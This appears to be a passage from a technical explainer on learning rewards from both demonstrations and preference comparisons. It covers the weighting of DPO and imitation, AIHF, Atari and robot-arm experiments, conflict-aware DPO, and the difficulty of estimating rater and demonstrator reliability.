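The weighted sum of DPO and imitation implicitly makes the same calculation. If the reference model is neutral, the sum equals the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of judgements. The mixing weight α is then the number of demonstrations per judgement, and β is the raters' reliability divided by the demonstrators', though few developers probably choose β with that in mind. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ therefore means assuming that there are as many demonstrations as judgements and that demonstrators are ten times as reliable as raters.

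Real demonstrators have far more than two options, so a demonstration can carry more information than a comparison, which gives at most one bit. But nobody observes which options a demonstrator considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong reward. For example, someone who wrote an essay about wine stains may never have thought of answering in two lines. If so, the essay is no evidence that they would have rejected the short answer.

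### Pooling the evidence or multiplying the odds

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. They compared joint estimation with ordinary RLHF, which learns from demonstrations first and then multiplies the resulting odds by a factor from the reward model.

In one example, two answers are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50 to 50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. With $\beta=1$, RLHF multiplies even odds by 6/4 and gives the first answer 60% of the time. The joint estimate pools the counts and gives the first answer 56 times out of 110, or 51%. Ten comparisons influence RLHF as much as ten thousand with the same split would, because its formula uses the proportions but not the counts.

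Multiplying odds also counts the same evidence twice. If unlimited data from each source favoured an answer by 3 to 1, RLHF with $\beta=1$ would favour it by 9 to 1, while the joint estimate would stay at 3 to 1. A developer who wants the best answer every time may still prefer the sharper odds.

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) alternates between two training steps. Reinforcement learning first trains the language model to score higher under the current reward model. The reward model then learns to score demonstrations above the language model's own answers, and chosen answers above rejected ones. A weight on the demonstrations sets how much they count relative to the preference comparisons.

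Li and colleagues tested AIHF on Pythia-1B, using 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data as demonstrations. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. "DPO plus imitation" is the weighted sum of the DPO and imitation losses.

| Training | Score with 5,000 preference pairs | Score with 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DPO plus imitation | 0.75 | 0.80 |
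| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF shrank from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of comparison pairs doubled, as expected if demonstrations mainly make up for scarce comparisons. The differences were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 pairs. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for DPO plus imitation and 63.2% for DPO. The jointly trained reward model was better than an ordinary one at judging reasoning (76.8% against 69.2%) but slightly worse at judging chat.

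In theory, sample counts alone would give imitation a weight of 208,000/61,100, or about 3.4. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in the weighted sum, and the average score rose from 63.5% to 63.8% to 64.3% as the weight fell. The best of these weights was about 34,000 times smaller than the one based on sample counts. One possible reason is that the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so further imitation had little to add.

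### What happens when the demonstrations are poor

In Li and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots and film reviews, the demonstrations were high-quality, and the preference pairs came from low- and medium-quality behaviour. The experiments therefore show what joint learning does when the demonstrators deserve more trust. The demonstrators in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) ranged from excellent to poor.

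Researchers trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert game tester. A reward model then learned from comparisons between 1.7-second clips of play, and reinforcement learning trained the agent on that reward while keeping an imitation loss on the recordings. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the hidden game score, which let the researchers run many experiments.

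Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, even with about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward appears, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

The next table covers the six games for which the paper lists scores at 6,800 comparisons both with and without demonstrations. The runs in the last column also used automatic labels that ranked clips from the recordings above clips of the agent's early play.

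| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Adding demonstrations to comparisons lowered the agent's score in Enduro and Breakout, where the demonstrator played worse than an agent trained on comparisons alone. It raised the score in Beamrider and Q*bert, where the demonstrator played far better than that agent. Seaquest doesn't fit this pattern, but agents there never learned to come up for air under any kind of training. Scores also varied between runs, especially in Breakout.

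The automatic labels make the strong assumption that the demonstrator is better than the agent in every clip. They helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best tactic, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the imitation loss during training, on a schedule that did not depend on the demonstrator's skill. This raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

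### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Robotics researchers have made explicit how far they trust each source. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. The robot uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights. It then shows the user pairs of movements, asks which they prefer, and updates its belief after each answer. The pairs are chosen to be informative and, in the later version of the method, easy to compare.

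The researchers set the demonstrators' reliability to 0.02 by hand, against 1 for the comparisons. Even with so little trust, adding one demonstration in simulation cut the number of comparisons the robot needed to reach the same accuracy from 30 to 10 in a driving task, from 35 to 10 in a lunar landing task and from 20 to 10 with a robot arm.

On the robot arm, using three demonstrations worked worse than using one, though still better than using none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' lower quality, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm. Their formula adds the demonstrations' features inside an exponent, so three similar demonstrations at a reliability of 0.02 count as much as one at 0.06. If the demonstrations are misleading, collecting more of them makes the robot assign a higher probability to the wrong reward unless someone lowers the reliability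 to compensate.

Fifteen people trained a physical robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task and preferred training it that way. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and some robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the target. These users could evidently judge movements more reliably than they could produce them. They did not find training with comparisons easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

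The joint likelihood is a product, so the order of the data doesn't affect the estimate. Order matters only while someone is still choosing which questions to ask. In sequential training, by contrast, the last stage can overwrite the first. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them later, because the robot can choose its questions based on them. Jeon and colleagues also found this order best in their simulations.

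### Preference pairs that contradict a score

A related method, from *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026), estimates a weight from the data before training starts. It uses preference pairs whose answers also have separate scores for a quality such as correctness, safety or brevity. In a conflict pair, the preferred answer has the worse score. Both signals are judgements of the same answers, and neither comes from demonstrations. But if the score were an answer's probability under a model trained on demonstrations, the conflict pairs would be the pessimistic pairs that HyPO treats specially.

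Liu and Yan convert each score to a cost, so that a worse score means a higher cost. Training on conflict pairs tends to raise the model's expected cost, and training on the other pairs, called matching pairs, tends to lower it. When DPO starts from the reference model, every pair has the same gradient weight. If each unit of cost difference also has about the same effect on the model, the two pressures balance when conflict pairs have an average weight of

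$$W=\frac{(1-p)\,\bar d_{\text{match}}}{p\,\bar d_{\text{conflict}}}$$

where $p$ is the share of conflict pairs and each $\bar d$ is the average size of the cost difference in that group. If 60% of pairs conflict, with an average difference of 2, and the others differ by 1.5 on average, $W$ is 0.5. When $W$ is 1 or more, the matching pairs already outweigh the conflict pairs, and plain DPO needs no correction.

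Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO) gives conflict pairs this weight on average, with the largest reductions for the most severe conflicts. It also adjusts the margin in the DPO loss during training if the expected cost keeps rising. The researchers checked the formula by training models at several weights and estimating where the cost stopped rising.

| Data | Conflict pairs | Predicted weight | Weight at which cost stopped rising |
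|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K, correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC, correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc, correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR, length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The formula correctly predicted that all five datasets needed a correction and that a sixth, with only 2.5% conflict pairs, did not. But for four of the five, the weight it gave was too high, which would leave some of the drift uncorrected. On the GSM8K pairs, where "preferred" meant a more detailed explanation, plain DPO raised the probability of a wrong answer by 12.9 percentage points and CoDPO raised it by 8.2. On Math-Calc, the increases were 7.1 and 6.6 points.

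In the comparison of methods on HelpSteer2, CoDPO cut the growth in expected answer length from 59 characters to 19. But in the experiment that varied the weights, the length grew by only 20 characters with plain DPO, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

CoDPO weights pairs to keep the expected cost near its starting level, not to determine whether the score or the rater is right. If people prefer a longer answer because it contains something they need, giving that pair less weight discounts a correct judgement.

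### Reliability is hard to estimate from the same data

In the joint model, doubling both reliabilities and halving the reward gap leaves every probability unchanged, so choice data alone can't determine the absolute scale. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem in training and rescaled their learned rewards to a fixed spread.

The ratio between the reliabilities matters more, and fitting it can give a strange result. In the example with 10 demonstrations of A and 30 judgements for B, the best-fitting reward under equal reliabilities gives the data a probability of about one in six billion. Fitting the reliabilities too sets the demonstrators' to zero and makes the raters nearly infallible, which raises the probability to one in 1,024. The demonstrations get no weight only because there are fewer of them. With 30 demonstrations and 10 judgements, the judgements would get no weight.

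Data on many prompts would help in judging how far to trust a source, since one that often contradicts itself is probably noisy. But a consistent source can still be inaccurate. Raters who all favour long answers, for example, will agree with one another and look reliable whether or not those answers are better. Measuring accuracy requires some answers whose quality is known independently. These are easy to get in mathematics but hard to get for advice or tone.

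Researchers therefore often fix the reliability in advance. Bıyık and colleagues raised the value they used from 0.02 to 0.2 in an experiment with error-free simulated demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which means an error rate of 5%. The human raters' actual error rate was between 5% and 10%, and their errors did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

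### Demonstrators and raters may want different things

The joint likelihood also assumes that everyone is trying to maximise the same reward. With a gap of $\ln 3$, the model predicts that both groups choose B 75% of the time. In the example, no demonstrator chose B and every rater did, so the compromise describes neither group. Giving each group its own reward would fit the data perfectly. More data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around the compromise but wouldn't make it more accurate.

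Even one person's demonstrations and preferences can differ systematically. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study by Basu and colleagues that suggests people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Treating their driving as a noisy version of what they want would make the car too bold, no matter how many hours of driving it learned from.

Raters can also have goals that the developer doesn't share. The score in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't penalise death, but Ibarz and colleagues' human raters marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Assuming that the raters were more reliable would have made these problems worse.

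A poor fit can show that two sources disagree by more than chance, but not which one to follow. If a bank's staff write terse answers and the public prefers chatty ones, the bank has to decide whose wishes to follow, and it may decide differently for account questions than for small talk. Jeon and colleagues say that how to combine different people's preferences fairly is an open problem. They also warn that a wrong model of human choice can produce a reward worse than one a designer writes by hand.
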